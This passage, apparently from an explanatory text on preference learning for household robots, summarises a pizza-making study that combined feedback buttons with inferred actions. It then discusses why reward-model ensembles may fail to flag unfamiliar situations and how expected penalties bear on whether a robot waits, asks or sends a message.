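Owners don't want to answer questions all day, and Cobot's users gave it less feedback over time. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore combined explicit feedback with preferences inferred from a person's own actions. Their robot passed ingredients to someone making a pizza. The person could press one button to indicate that the robot's last action suited them better than the alternatives, or another to indicate that it didn't. The algorithm also assumed that the person preferred each action they took to the others available. If someone adds cheese before sauce, they probably want the robot to hand over the cheese first.

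In simulation, combining buttons and actions gave an average error of 0.15 in the estimated preferences, compared with 0.25 for buttons alone and 0.24 for actions alone. But the simulated person gave feedback at every step and never pressed the wrong button.

With 21 real participants, who each made three pizzas, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

| Feedback used | Error in estimated preferences | Robot actions that conflict with the preferences |
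|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.01 | 47% |
| Person's actions only | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |

*Results from the real pizza-making sessions of Candon and colleagues.*

Estimating preferences from the person's actions alone led to the fewest conflicts, so the buttons may have added little. Candon and colleagues estimated the preferences after the sessions and then simulated what a robot would do with them, so the participants never worked with a robot that had adapted to them. Even with the best method, about a third of the simulated robot's actions went against what the participants had said they wanted.

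The method assumes that the robot should follow the same preferences as the person. That is plausible for the order of cheese and sauce but often false for manners. A woman who calls out to her husband while he is on the phone may not want a robot to do so, and a robot that watched the family interrupt the au pair would learn to interrupt the au pair too. The woman's actions might still be good evidence of, for example, when she likes the house to be quiet.

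### Recognising an unfamiliar case

A robot will still meet situations that none of this data covers, and it would be better for it to ask or wait than to act on a bad score. One way to detect these situations is to train several reward models on the same answers and compare their scores. For example, five models might each divide the weight of ln 4 differently between the phone and the door.

| Weight on phone | Weight on door | Lead of waiting, door closed | Lead of waiting, door open |
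|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 1.19 | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| −1.00 | 2.39 | 1.39 | −1.00 |

*Five reward models that fit the survey equally well. A positive lead means that waiting scores higher than speaking.*

The models give the same answer when the door is closed. When it is open, their answers range from a clear preference for waiting to a clear preference for speaking. A robot could treat that spread as a sign that the survey doesn't determine the answer.

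But the models disagree only because they start with different weights. If the developer starts all five at zero or penalises large weights, they all arrive at the equal split in the third row. All five then favour waiting by 0.69, so there is no disagreement to warn the robot. Training each model on a different sample of the answers doesn't help, because the phone and the closed door occur together in every sample.

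The models will also agree if they all lack the same information. If none has an input for a silent video call, each gives the call the same score as an empty room. If every recorded attempt shows the spoon in front of the mouth, five models could easily all learn that further back is better. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a case is familiar. A single model's confidence may be no better, since LeVine and colleagues found that their model was most overconfident about slightly unfamiliar summaries.

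*GRACE* suggests using ensembles of this kind to improve its classifier of disputed scenes, but leaves this to future work. They might not suit that purpose, because models can agree in their predictions about a scene that people disagree about. If respondents are evenly split, five good models will all predict an even split.

A robot that knows it is uncertain still has to decide what to do. Suppose the penalty is 1 for interrupting someone who wants quiet and also 1 for staying silent when she wants to know, and the robot thinks there is a 65% chance that she wants quiet. Waiting has an average penalty of 0.35. Asking her aloud whether it may interrupt is itself an interruption, so its average penalty is 0.65. A message on her screen might have a penalty of 0.1, so the robot should send one if it can. If the smoke alarm is going off, the penalty for silence is far greater than 1, and waiting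 is no longer the cautious choice.

The robot could also ask her after the call whether it should have spoken. Her answer would come too late for this parcel, but it would be a judgement about a call with the door open, a situation the survey did not cover.
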